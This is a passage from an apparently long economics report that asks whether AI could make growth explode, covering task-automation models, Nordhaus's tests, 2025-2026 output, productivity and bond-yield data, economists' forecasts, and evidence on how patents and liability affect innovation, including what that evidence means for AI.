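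As the AI workforce grows, the tasks it already does get cheaper and receive a smaller share of spending. Taking on new tasks raises that share again. If q falls at the required rate, the two effects cancel, and a larger AI workforce keeps raising output as it would with σ at 1. If q falls more slowly, nearly all spending goes to people's tasks, and growth depends on how quickly AI takes those tasks over.

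If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3, the ratio of human tasks to AI tasks, q, must fall by 38% each time the AI workforce doubles. If AI starts with 5% of tasks, it must be doing 87% of them after ten doublings. For output to become infinite by a given date, the economy would have to automate its last task by that date.

Past automation was far slower. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines' share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so q fell about 3% a year. Automation at that pace could keep up with a machine workforce growing about 4% a year. But the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has been doubling every ten months. To keep up with that, q would have to fall 44% a year, even before counting better software. The extension shows that an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks, but only if automation spreads much faster than it ever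 has.

### How economists measure σ

Nobody can observe σ between tasks directly, so economists usually look at how firms respond when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If that ratio rises 10% and firms use 4% to 5% more capital per worker, the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti attribute an estimate in this range to Young's *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (2025). Most studies that follow American firms or the American economy over time also find values below 1. Some comparisons between countries, such as John Duffy and Chris Papageorgiou's in 2000, find values above 1.

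Young also finds that the productivity of capital and labour trade off against each other over the long run. He cautiously suggests that tasks passing from one to the other may explain this. Jones and Tonetti see a similar pattern in private business, where labour's productivity in this sense rose 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023 and capital's fell 1.0% a year. Capital's productivity fell because the existing stock of machines had to cover more tasks, which left less capital for each one, not because machines got worse.

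This movement of tasks makes the elasticity depend on how long firms have to respond. When drivers' wages rise, a warehouse can at first do little more than buy slightly better forklifts, since each still needs a driver. Years later it may install forklifts that drive themselves. A study covering decades would therefore find a higher elasticity than one covering a few years, even though σ between driving and the warehouse's other tasks had not changed.

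Economists cannot infer σ from stable income shares either, because Aghion and colleagues showed that steady automation can keep those shares stable even when σ is below 1. Capital's share of income also settles at a constant level in Jones and Tonetti's middle scenario, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

The level at which capital's share settles also determines whether growth in this scenario eventually explodes. With the other numbers unchanged, the dividing line is a share of about 38%. The March draft gives 36%, just below that line, but its formula and listed parameters give 1/(3.46 × 0.7), or 41%. At 41%, the feedback strength Φ is 1.13 instead of 0.95, and growth explodes even if past patterns continue. One of the printed numbers must be wrong, and the draft warns that its numbers may change. Jones's slides from May show a share of 38.2%. The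 forecast for 2075 depends much less on where the share settles, because growth takes so long to approach its long-run path.

### Two critiques of the slow forecast

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. He was responding to their January draft, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration. He suggests five changes:

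- Inventors could aim at the tasks that hold production back, whereas new ideas in the model improve machines at every task by the same percentage.
- Ideas about AI could form a separate stock and speed up further AI research.
- AI could make research itself more productive, so estimates from the past 40 years or more would no longer apply.
- Digital workers could accumulate separately from ordinary machines.
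- People and machines could do a task together, so that better machines also raise people's output on the tasks that remain.

The third change could have a large effect. If AI reduced β from 3 to 2, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, and growth would eventually explode in the past-patterns scenario. The first is a smaller change than it seems, because inventors have always had a reason to work on bottlenecks, where tasks are expensive and the savings are largest, and the historical pace of automation already reflects their efforts. The model already allows a machine to replace a person completely at any task it can do, so digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that the model's ordinary machines do badly. Coey has not built the alternative model, and he concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than working them out.

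Peter McCluskey, the blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, disputes Jones and Tonetti's pace of automation. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Because the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, he infers that automation of physical work will follow, and he expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any remaining tasks that growth requires. After that, he writes, the low σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. Other weak links, such as energy, would remain.

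Jones and Tonetti's model does not contradict McCluskey, because it also predicts explosive growth once machines can do every task. The dispute is over when that will happen. People did 19% of tasks in 2023. If that share keeps falling at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, it will take about 41 years to halve. To reach 1% by 2030, it would have to shrink by about a third every year. McCluskey's main evidence for such a break comes from tests of computer work, which are a poor guide to how quickly machines will learn physical tasks such as rewiring a house.

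### Robots and the last weak links

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon robots can do physical work. Several of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades are physical, and Moravec's paradox suggests that physical tasks are the hardest to automate. Jones's slides use self-driving cars as a warning, because more than twenty years have passed since driverless vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

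McCluskey thinks the main obstacle has changed. Robot software, he says, can now learn about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, while the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. He points to two systems from 2024. With ALOHA Unleashed, Google DeepMind taught two-armed robots to tie shoelaces and hang up shirts. Physical Intelligence built π0, a general model for controlling robots, and used it to fold laundry. These demonstrations suggest that machines can handle fabric and do work that requires dexterity, using learning methods that work for many tasks rather than a separate program for each.

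They are weaker evidence about jobs. A robot that performs each step correctly 99% of the time finishes a 50-step job without an error only 61% of the time, and if a person must stand by to correct it, the firm still pays that person's wage. An electrician in an old building also finds different wiring in every wall. The effect of robots on growth depends on how often they finish a whole job unattended in an unfamiliar place, and whether they cost less than the worker.

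### The measurement that would narrow the gap most

A better estimate of σ would help, but the rate at which tasks are automated has a wider plausible range and a larger effect. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises Φ from 0.88 to 1.3. Halving their automation rate lowers Φ to about 0.6, while using the rate they find in the computer industry, 4.2% a year, raises it to about 2.2. The automation rate also determines whether Davidson and colleagues' explosion still occurs when σ is low, and whether McCluskey is right about 2030.

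Jones and Tonetti rely on ChatGPT for this pace. They note that in 2024 Benjamin Jones and the economist Xiaojie Liu inferred the share of automated tasks from industry data, but only by assuming that automation and better machines were the sole sources of productivity growth. Statisticians could instead follow a fixed list of tasks in the same workplaces every year and record who or what does each one, how much human supervision it needs and what it costs. The list should give physical work its full weight. If people start with 19% of tasks, two years at the historical pace would leave them with 18.4%, while two years at the pace McCluskey's forecast requires would leave them with about 8%. Even a fairly crude survey could detect that difference long before it appeared in the growth rate. The cost records would also show how spending shifts as some tasks get cheaper, which economists need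 to know to estimate σ between tasks.

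## What output, investment and market prices show

Nobody runs a yearly survey of tasks like that yet, so economists have to look for an acceleration in existing government statistics and market data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus set out six tests of whether such an acceleration was near.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, firms combine labour with "information capital", such as computers and software. Output then grows at the rate

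capital's share of income × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

Effective capital rises when firms buy more machines and when the machines get better. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that capital's share of income rises. As that share rises, the same growth in capital adds more to output growth. If effective capital grows 15% a year and labour does not grow, output grows 6% a year when capital's share is 40% and 12% when it is 80%.

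In Nordhaus's example, capital gets 10% more productive every year, the workforce is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years. Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, and his simulation reaches that rate when capital's share of income passes 80%. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that growth accelerates in this example even though the rate of innovation never changes.

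He concluded that a singularity was not near. Four tests were negative or ambiguous, and the two positive ones implied it was about a century away.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newest American data |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous | Most estimates below 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Up since 2019, but only to its long-run average |
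| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, reaching 80% around 2100 | Yes, at a record 47% |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Computing power is, total capital probably not |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over a century away | Probably yes |
| Productivity is rising fast in industries that use computers | No | Not in manufacturing |

The productivity result has changed most. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year it rose 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade but is not yet unusually fast. Output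 per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, so these figures overstate growth in total factor productivity.

Capital's share gives the most support to the idea of an approaching singularity. Workers received 52.7% of the sector's output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3% is counted here as capital's share. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, Nordhaus's fastest trend, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, close to his original date. But it includes depreciation, royalties and monopoly profits as well as the return on machines. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% in a year, and a chip shortage or strong demand could cause such a rise even if no machine replaced a worker.

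The results of the two capital stock tests depend on how computers are counted. American private capital is worth more than two years of output, so even spending 2% of output on AI hardware every year would raise the growth rate of total capital by less than one percentage point, before depreciation. But the stock of computers is growing very fast when measured by the calculations it can perform.

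Nordhaus designed the sixth test to catch gains that official statistics miss. If computers were improving much faster than statisticians realise, the industries that use them would show rapid productivity growth without an obvious cause. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year to the third quarter and has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year. That is hard to reconcile with the 2.4% gain for business as a whole, since these companies produce more than half of business output.

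The tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at predicting when one will begin. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, but the theory he was testing predicts those trends will bend. The tests could also miss an acceleration that began in research, as Trammell and Korinek warned.

### Output growth in 2025 and 2026

American output has grown unevenly. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives annual rates of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth. The rate was 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. These rates show how much output would grow if a quarter's pace lasted all year, so output actually rose about 1.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The economy grew more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000, so the latest rate is well within past experience.

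Quarterly data can reveal a large acceleration in growth much sooner than a small one. Suppose growth typically differs from its average by 2.5 percentage points in any quarter. A one-point rise in the average would then take about 25 quarters to detect, while a five-point rise would be detectable almost at once. The figures so far are good evidence against a jump to 7% growth, but weak evidence about a move from 2% to 3%.

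World growth also shows no break from its trend. In January 2026, before war in Iran raised oil prices, the International Monetary Fund estimated growth of 3.3% for 2025 and forecast the same for 2026. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, grew more than 8% in 2025. Its growth shows how much a boom in AI hardware can help a small economy that sells it, but is weak evidence of how much the hardware helps its buyers.

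### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever uses it, so a construction boom can look like the start of an acceleration. But construction raises growth only while spending on it is rising. If a country's spending on data centres goes from 1% to 2% of output in a year, that adds about one percentage point to growth. If spending stays at 2% the next year, it adds almost nothing more, so lasting growth has to come from what people do with the data centres.

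Imports reduce the effect of construction further. A $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of foreign chips adds only $4 billion to American output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the third quarter's faster growth mainly to investment, and notes that imports also rose. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8%, compared with 4.3% for output. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that lower investment in housing has so far offset the boom in data centres.

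These effects explain why estimates of AI's contribution differ so much. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up only about 4% of output. He did not subtract imported equipment or allow for other investment that might have taken place instead, so his figure is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

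Using AI probably contributed less. By August 2025, workers reported that it saved them 1.6% of work hours. If they had spent all of that time on equally productive work, output would have grown about 0.6 percentage points a year faster since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. AI systems have improved a great deal since August 2025, and nobody has a comparable figure for late 2026.

Investment, however, is already exceptionally high. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, so its growth has slowed.

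Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, about 0.2% of American output. At that rate, the commitments equal 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, as it just had, it would total that much in about two years. The commitments show how much growth the company and its suppliers expect. They don't measure output, and adding them to cloud companies' construction plans may count the same data centres twice.

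Several measurement problems affect all these comparisons:

- **Revisions.** The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%, almost a full point below the second. The first estimate of productivity growth was 3.6%, not 4.9%.
- **Depreciation.** Gross domestic product (GDP) counts a replacement chip as new output. If chips last five years, a fifth of the original investment goes each year on standing still.
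- **Falling prices.** If a firm gets the same answers from AI for a tenth of the price, its spending falls 90%. Output appears to shrink unless statisticians recognise the price cut.
- **Hidden investment.** Firms that reorganise around AI create value that official figures miss, as in the productivity J-curve.

Nordhaus noted that the price problem matters mainly for goods that people consume directly. When a carmaker uses AI, statisticians may credit the gain to the wrong industry, but cheaper or better cars still show up in total output.

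### The missing white-collar jobs

If machines were replacing people on a large scale, the effect might appear in employment before it appeared in output. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

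The report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do little office work unaided. Firms had hired heavily during the pandemic boom, and interest rates then rose sharply. Any of these could have pushed employment below a trend projected from earlier years. Comparing similar firms that did and did not adopt AI would provide better evidence.

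The gap, about 1% of American jobs, is also small compared with what a singularity would require. If AI did all of that work for free and everyone affected found an equally productive job elsewhere, output would rise once, by roughly 1%.

### What interest rates should reveal

Unlike output data, which describe the past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors who expected either explosive growth or human extinction would demand much higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. In both cases people have less reason to save. If they are about to become rich, an extra dollar later is worth little to them, and if they may die, they may never spend it.

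The formula is the supply-of-capital equation from Hanson's model with one more term:

real interest rate = p + a·g + yearly risk of extinction

As before, p is impatience and a is risk aversion, while g is here the growth in consumption per person that investors expect. Economists often set a to 1, which they call log utility. With a at 1, p at 2% and no risk of extinction, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 4%, and expected growth of 20% gives 22%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate at 2% growth from 4% to about 9%.

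A long-term rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect. Suppose short-term real rates are always two percentage points above growth. If everyone knew that growth would be 2% for ten years and 20% for the next twenty, the 30-year real rate would be (10 × 4% + 20 × 22%)/30 = 16%.

Uncertainty about growth weakens the signal considerably. A promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth 30 cents today in the slow-growth case and less than one cent in the fast-growth case. If the fast-growth case has a 10% chance, the promise is still worth about 27 cents, because there is a 90% chance of the case in which it is worth 30 cents.

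| Chance that 20% growth starts in ten years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 16.0% |

Actual rates are lower than all of these. The real yield on ten-year American government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year yield was around 3% in August, near an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). Investors do not treat explosive growth as likely. But even the formula's rate for ordinary growth is a percentage point too high, perhaps because people accept lower returns on very safe assets. Bond yields therefore do not rule out that investors see about a 10% chance of explosive growth.

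### Objections to the argument

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. The second possibility is realistic if few traders expect transformative AI that soon. Someone who expected yields to rise could bet against long-term bonds. If the 30-year real yield rose from 3% to 6%, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity would lose about 59% of its value. But the bet pays off only once other investors come to agree, which might take a decade, and nobody can collect on a bet on extinction. People who expect fast growth may prefer to buy shares in AI companies.

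The gains may also go to a minority. Suppose average consumption will rise 20% next year, but each person has a 10% chance of consuming 3.9 times as much and a 90% chance of consuming 10% less. If people cannot insure against the loss, they will want to save. The same formula, applied to each person's own prospects, gives a real interest rate of about −0.5% instead of 22%. This objection is serious because it reverses the prediction, but it depends on nobody knowing who will win. Known winners would borrow against their future income and push rates back up.

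Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth makes future money less valuable when it brings more of the same goods, but can make it more valuable when it brings new kinds of goods. For example, someone who expected to be able to buy an extra decade of healthy life in 2040 would have a strong reason to save now.

### Why yields rose in 2026

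Real rates have recently risen, as Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. Rangvid (2026), in *Why are yields rising?*, calculates that average ten-year yields in five large economies rose by one percentage point between late February and September. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the American rise was in real yields, not expected inflation. Stephen Miran, a former White House economic adviser, attributes high real rates to rapid growth ahead. In the table above, a one-point rise in the 30-year rate would correspond to the chance of explosive growth rising from zero to about a quarter.

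Most of the evidence favours explanations for high interest rates other than expected growth. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) answers Miran with historical data in which real rates and growth have no clear relationship. Rangvid also rejects expected growth as the cause and blames the extra return that investors demand for lending to indebted governments. The Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026) reports a poll of financial economists in which about 80% agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to higher yields.

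AI can also raise interest rates when nobody expects a singularity, because its builders need to borrow. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Robertson. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that this borrowing explains much. Long-term yields barely moved when investors sold AI shares in early November over fears of stricter rules for data centres. But the ten-year yield fell from over 5.3% to 5.1% during a slide in AI shares in October, so the two episodes do not settle how much AI borrowing raises rates.

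Bond yields after the release of new AI models provide more systematic evidence. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term US yields tended to fall after major releases in 2023 and 2024. Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (2026) also associates releases with a lower natural interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* suggests that rates may fall because AI makes people save more as a precaution and expect healthier public finances. Prices respond only to surprises, so yields may also have fallen because investors had expected better models. Either way, the releases did not persuade bond investors that explosive growth was closer.

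### What economists forecast

Surveys can measure growth expectations directly, whereas bond prices also move for other reasons. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters about the American economy. The median economist expected growth of roughly 2.5% a year. Even on the assumption that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the median forecast was between 3% and 4%.

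Output doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth and in 20 years at 3.5%. Most of these economists evidently think that very capable AI would not by itself make growth explode. This view fits the models with weak links and slow adoption far better than those with strong feedback. But economists base such forecasts largely on the same steady growth record whose relevance is in dispute, so their answers are not independent evidence against an explosion.

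## Do patents and liability change the speed of innovation?

A law that makes one technology less profitable might reduce total research, or it might only move researchers to something else. These effects are hard to tell apart because most studies compare a field that a law affected with a similar field that it did not. Suppose each field has 100 researchers, and a new law leads ten to leave the affected field for the other. The affected field now has 18% fewer researchers than the other, although the total is the same. An economist comparing the two would find a large effect but could not tell from the gap alone whether innovation had slowed or changed direction.

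The effect of patents on innovation is especially hard to judge. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017) names three effects that economists need to measure: the extent to which stronger patents encourage new inventions, how much others learn from patent disclosures, and how patents on existing inventions affect work that builds on those inventions. The best natural experiments measure only the third.

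### Rights over human genes

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and released its data freely. A private company, Celera, started in 1999 and published a draft of the genome in 2001. Some genes were at first available only from Celera, and firms had to negotiate a licence to use those data commercially. Celera lost this control over each gene when the public project resequenced it in 2002 or 2003.

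Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had given priority to genes of known medical importance. After adjusting for this in several ways, Williams estimates the reduction in research and products at 20% to 30%. Her individual estimates vary more widely, from 12% to 35% when she adjusts for earlier publications on each gene.

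She also compared Celera genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research did not predict which genes came first. The extra year of Celera's rights left the 2003 group about a year behind, even years later, in the share of genes that scientists had linked to a disease or another trait.

These results do not show that Celera slowed genetics as a whole, because some researchers may have worked on other genes instead. Celera's entry also led the public project to move its planned completion from 2005 to 2003. Celera held rights over only 6% of genes, so a quarter less research on those genes is about 1.5% of all gene research. That would be a small loss if the prospect of such rights brought the sequencing of the whole genome forward by two years. Williams suggests that a single payment could have rewarded Celera without restricting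 research.

In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams reported evidence that gene patents, by contrast, had on average no quantitatively important effect on later research and products. They matched the gene sequences in American patent applications to later papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests, then compared genes in successful applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which mean that similar applications can succeed or fail by luck. Both methods supported this conclusion. The study does not show whether the hope of a patent encouraged anyone to look for the genes in the first place.

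### Patents that courts struck down

*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) covers many more industries. It studies 1,357 decisions made between 1983 and 2008 by the American appeals court for patents. The court struck down at least part of the patent in 39% of them.

A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and the share of cases in which a judge voted against the patent ranged from 24% to 76%. If three judges each vote against patents 30% of the time, independently of one another, a patent loses about 22% of the time, compared with about 65% if each votes against patents 60% of the time. Galasso and Schankerman in effect compared patents assigned to strict panels with patents assigned to lenient ones.

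They measured later innovation by counting how often other owners' patents cited the disputed one over the next five years. Inventors have to cite a relevant patent even after a court has struck it down, so citation counts are comparable for upheld and invalidated patents. Invalidating a patent increased citations by about 50%. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that firms were starting new projects and not just reacting to publicity.

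| Field | Change in citations after a patent falls |
|---|---|
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | +320% |
| Electronics | +203% |
| Computers and communications | +178% |
| Drugs, chemicals and mechanical technology | No clear change |

The figure for electronics is the least reliable, because the effect disappears when each field is analysed separately. In medical instruments, applications to sell new devices also rose, so the result there does not depend on citations.

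Nearly all of the average effect came from small firms building on large firms' former patents. Small firms' citations of those patents rose by about 520%. Large firms owned about a fifth of the patents, and small firms were about half of those citing them, so these citations alone account for an average rise of 520% × 0.2 × 0.5 = 52%.

The sample consists of valuable patents that someone thought worth litigating, so the effect of a typical patent is probably smaller. The court also ruled after the inventor had done the work. Galasso and Schankerman stress that removing an existing patent is different from never granting it, since inventors who expected no patent might have invented less.

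### Why the results differ

Patents block later work mainly when the patent owner and the later innovator cannot agree on a licence. Suppose a small firm's improvement is equally likely to earn $4 million or $10 million, and only the firm knows which. If the patent owner asks for just under $4 million, the firm always accepts. If the owner asks for just under $10 million, the firm accepts half the time, which brings in almost $5 million on average. The owner therefore asks for the higher fee, and half of such improvements never happen.

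The problem grows with the number of patents. If a product needs licences from ten owners and each is 90% likely to agree, the firm gets all ten only 35% of the time. Computers and medical devices typically combine many patented parts, while a drug usually depends on a few patents, which fits the pattern in the table. Kitch's theory that one owner can coordinate a whole field also works only where bargaining over licences succeeds.

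Celera's rights were unusually hard to bargain over. Firms often negotiated a licence only after they had paid for their research, when they were in a weak position. They also had to reveal their ideas to Celera, which developed products of its own. Academics could use the data freely, but one told Williams she was unsure whether she could share them with her students. In the study of gene patents, by contrast, the sequences were public whether or not the patent was granted. Restricting access to data may therefore slow research more than patenting what the data describe.

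### Liability and research

Liability law can also either increase or reduce research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs in the 1980s. At low and moderate costs, firms with more liability did more research and introduced more products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. For the average firm, liability raised research intensity by 15%, for example from 4% of sales to 4.6%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, as one would expect if firms were trying to make their products safer.

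This was not a natural experiment, so the same pattern could appear even if liability had no effect on research. Firms that innovate more may sell riskier products and therefore pay more for insurance. A 2017 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo provides better evidence for the positive effect. It found that when American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, inventors patented fewer medical devices. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits probably had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

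The clearest case of liability slowing innovation is in medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants broke apart inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. After similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants, DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves and pacemakers.

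In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. If patents measured progress exactly, ten years' worth of progress would have taken almost 16 years at the lower rate. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had other suppliers. Firms shifted little of their implant research to other devices, so innovation seems to have slowed and not only changed direction. Patents on the plastics did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

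In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patents recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer the recovery only as an illustration, since they did not estimate the law's effect precisely. Patents did not rise above the old trend afterwards, which suggests that firms had abandoned the missing inventions rather than postponed them. The study puts the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but it does not subtract the injuries that some of them would have caused.

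Lawsuits against device makers themselves seem to have narrower effects. Galasso and Luo report in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that both the defendants and their rivals introduced fewer new products in the categories where people sued. Other categories were unaffected and patenting did not slow, so the lawsuits seem to have redirected innovation more than they slowed it.

### Three American limits on liability

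Congress has also limited liability for whole industries. None of these laws has a good comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the studies above.

Makers of nuclear reactors said they would not build commercial plants if one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required $60 million of private insurance per plant, provided up to $500 million more from the government, and ruled out claims beyond that. The industry barely existed at the time, and orders stayed rare for another six years. They rose sharply after General Electric offered a complete plant at a fixed price in 1963. Utilities later cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, although the liability limit still applied. High interest rates, slower growth in demand for electricity, stricter safety rules and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 all explain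 the collapse better than liability does. There was little invention in reactor design either, since American utilities kept building variants of the same water-cooled design. The limit may have been necessary to start the industry, but it was clearly not enough to keep it growing.

In the early 1980s, parents who believed that the whooping cough vaccine had harmed their children sued its makers. The price of the combined vaccine that included it rose from about 20 cents a dose in 1980 to more than $11 in 1986, and at one point only one company was supplying it. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 made lawsuits against manufacturers much harder and created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates families without proof of fault.

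Supply became more secure, although several childhood vaccines ran short again in 2001 and 2002. Invention increased too, and the childhood schedule gained vaccines against hepatitis B, chickenpox and several other diseases. Galasso and Luo cite research by Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies to increase vaccination were associated with a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new vaccines. One was the 1986 scheme, but the other two increased demand directly, through Medicare coverage of flu vaccines and a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, so the combined figure does not measure the effect of the liability change alone. Advances in biotechnology and large government purchases also made new vaccines more attractive. American infants began to receive a safer whooping cough vaccine in the 1990s, but Japan had used it since 1981, before the American law.

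American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits over accidents involving planes that were often decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the maker once a plane was 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, resumed production after the law passed, as it had promised. By 2000 the industry was shipping about 2,800 planes a year.

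The promise makes this the best evidence of the three that a liability limit raised output. But shipments were still only about a sixth of the 1978 level, and the boom of the late 1990s also helped. Fuel prices, a shrinking number of pilots and a large stock of used planes had also contributed to the original decline. The law did less to encourage invention. Cessna returned with updated versions of old models, while the most original new plane, which had a parachute for the whole aircraft, came from Cirrus. Cirrus had no fleet of old planes that could expose it to lawsuits, and the law would not protect its new ones for 18 years.

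### How far this applies to AI

AI changes much faster than any of these technologies. The patents in Galasso and Schankerman's sample were on average ten years old when the court ruled, while a leading AI model loses half its revenue share in twelve weeks. Most AI techniques would be out of date before an appeals court could invalidate the patents on them. But short delays matter more in AI. If software efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, a developer who falls a year behind has software only 40% as efficient as the leader's. The fear of lawsuits can also affect innovation much faster than the lawsuits themselves. Implant patenting, for example, began to fall in the year Vitek went bankrupt.

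Most evidence on liability limits comes from products that injure their own users. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that small planes had fewer accidents once they became too old for their makers to be sued, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Strangers harmed by an AI system cannot protect themselves this way, and customers have little reason to pay for strangers' safety. Removing liability would therefore weaken safety research more in AI than it did in aviation. Nuclear power is the closest comparison, but it has had too few serious accidents to show how its liability limit affected safety.

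The leading AI developers also differ from the firms that liability drove away. DuPont could give up implants at almost no cost, whereas an AI laboratory would have no business left without AI. Large legal bills have not stopped these companies so far. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For ordinary accidents, then, the leading laboratories are probably in the range where Viscusi and Moore found that liability increases research, although nobody has measured this.

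Liability may affect the AI laboratories' customers more than the laboratories themselves. Galasso and Luo expect it to deter suppliers most where a large company sells a general-purpose input to many small firms and the harm is hard to predict, and they name AI and robotics as examples. A developer that earns little from medical robots but could face huge claims over them might refuse to supply its models to their makers. Chip makers, cloud companies and insurers could make the same choice. That would slow the use of AI in risky fields much more than research in the laboratories.

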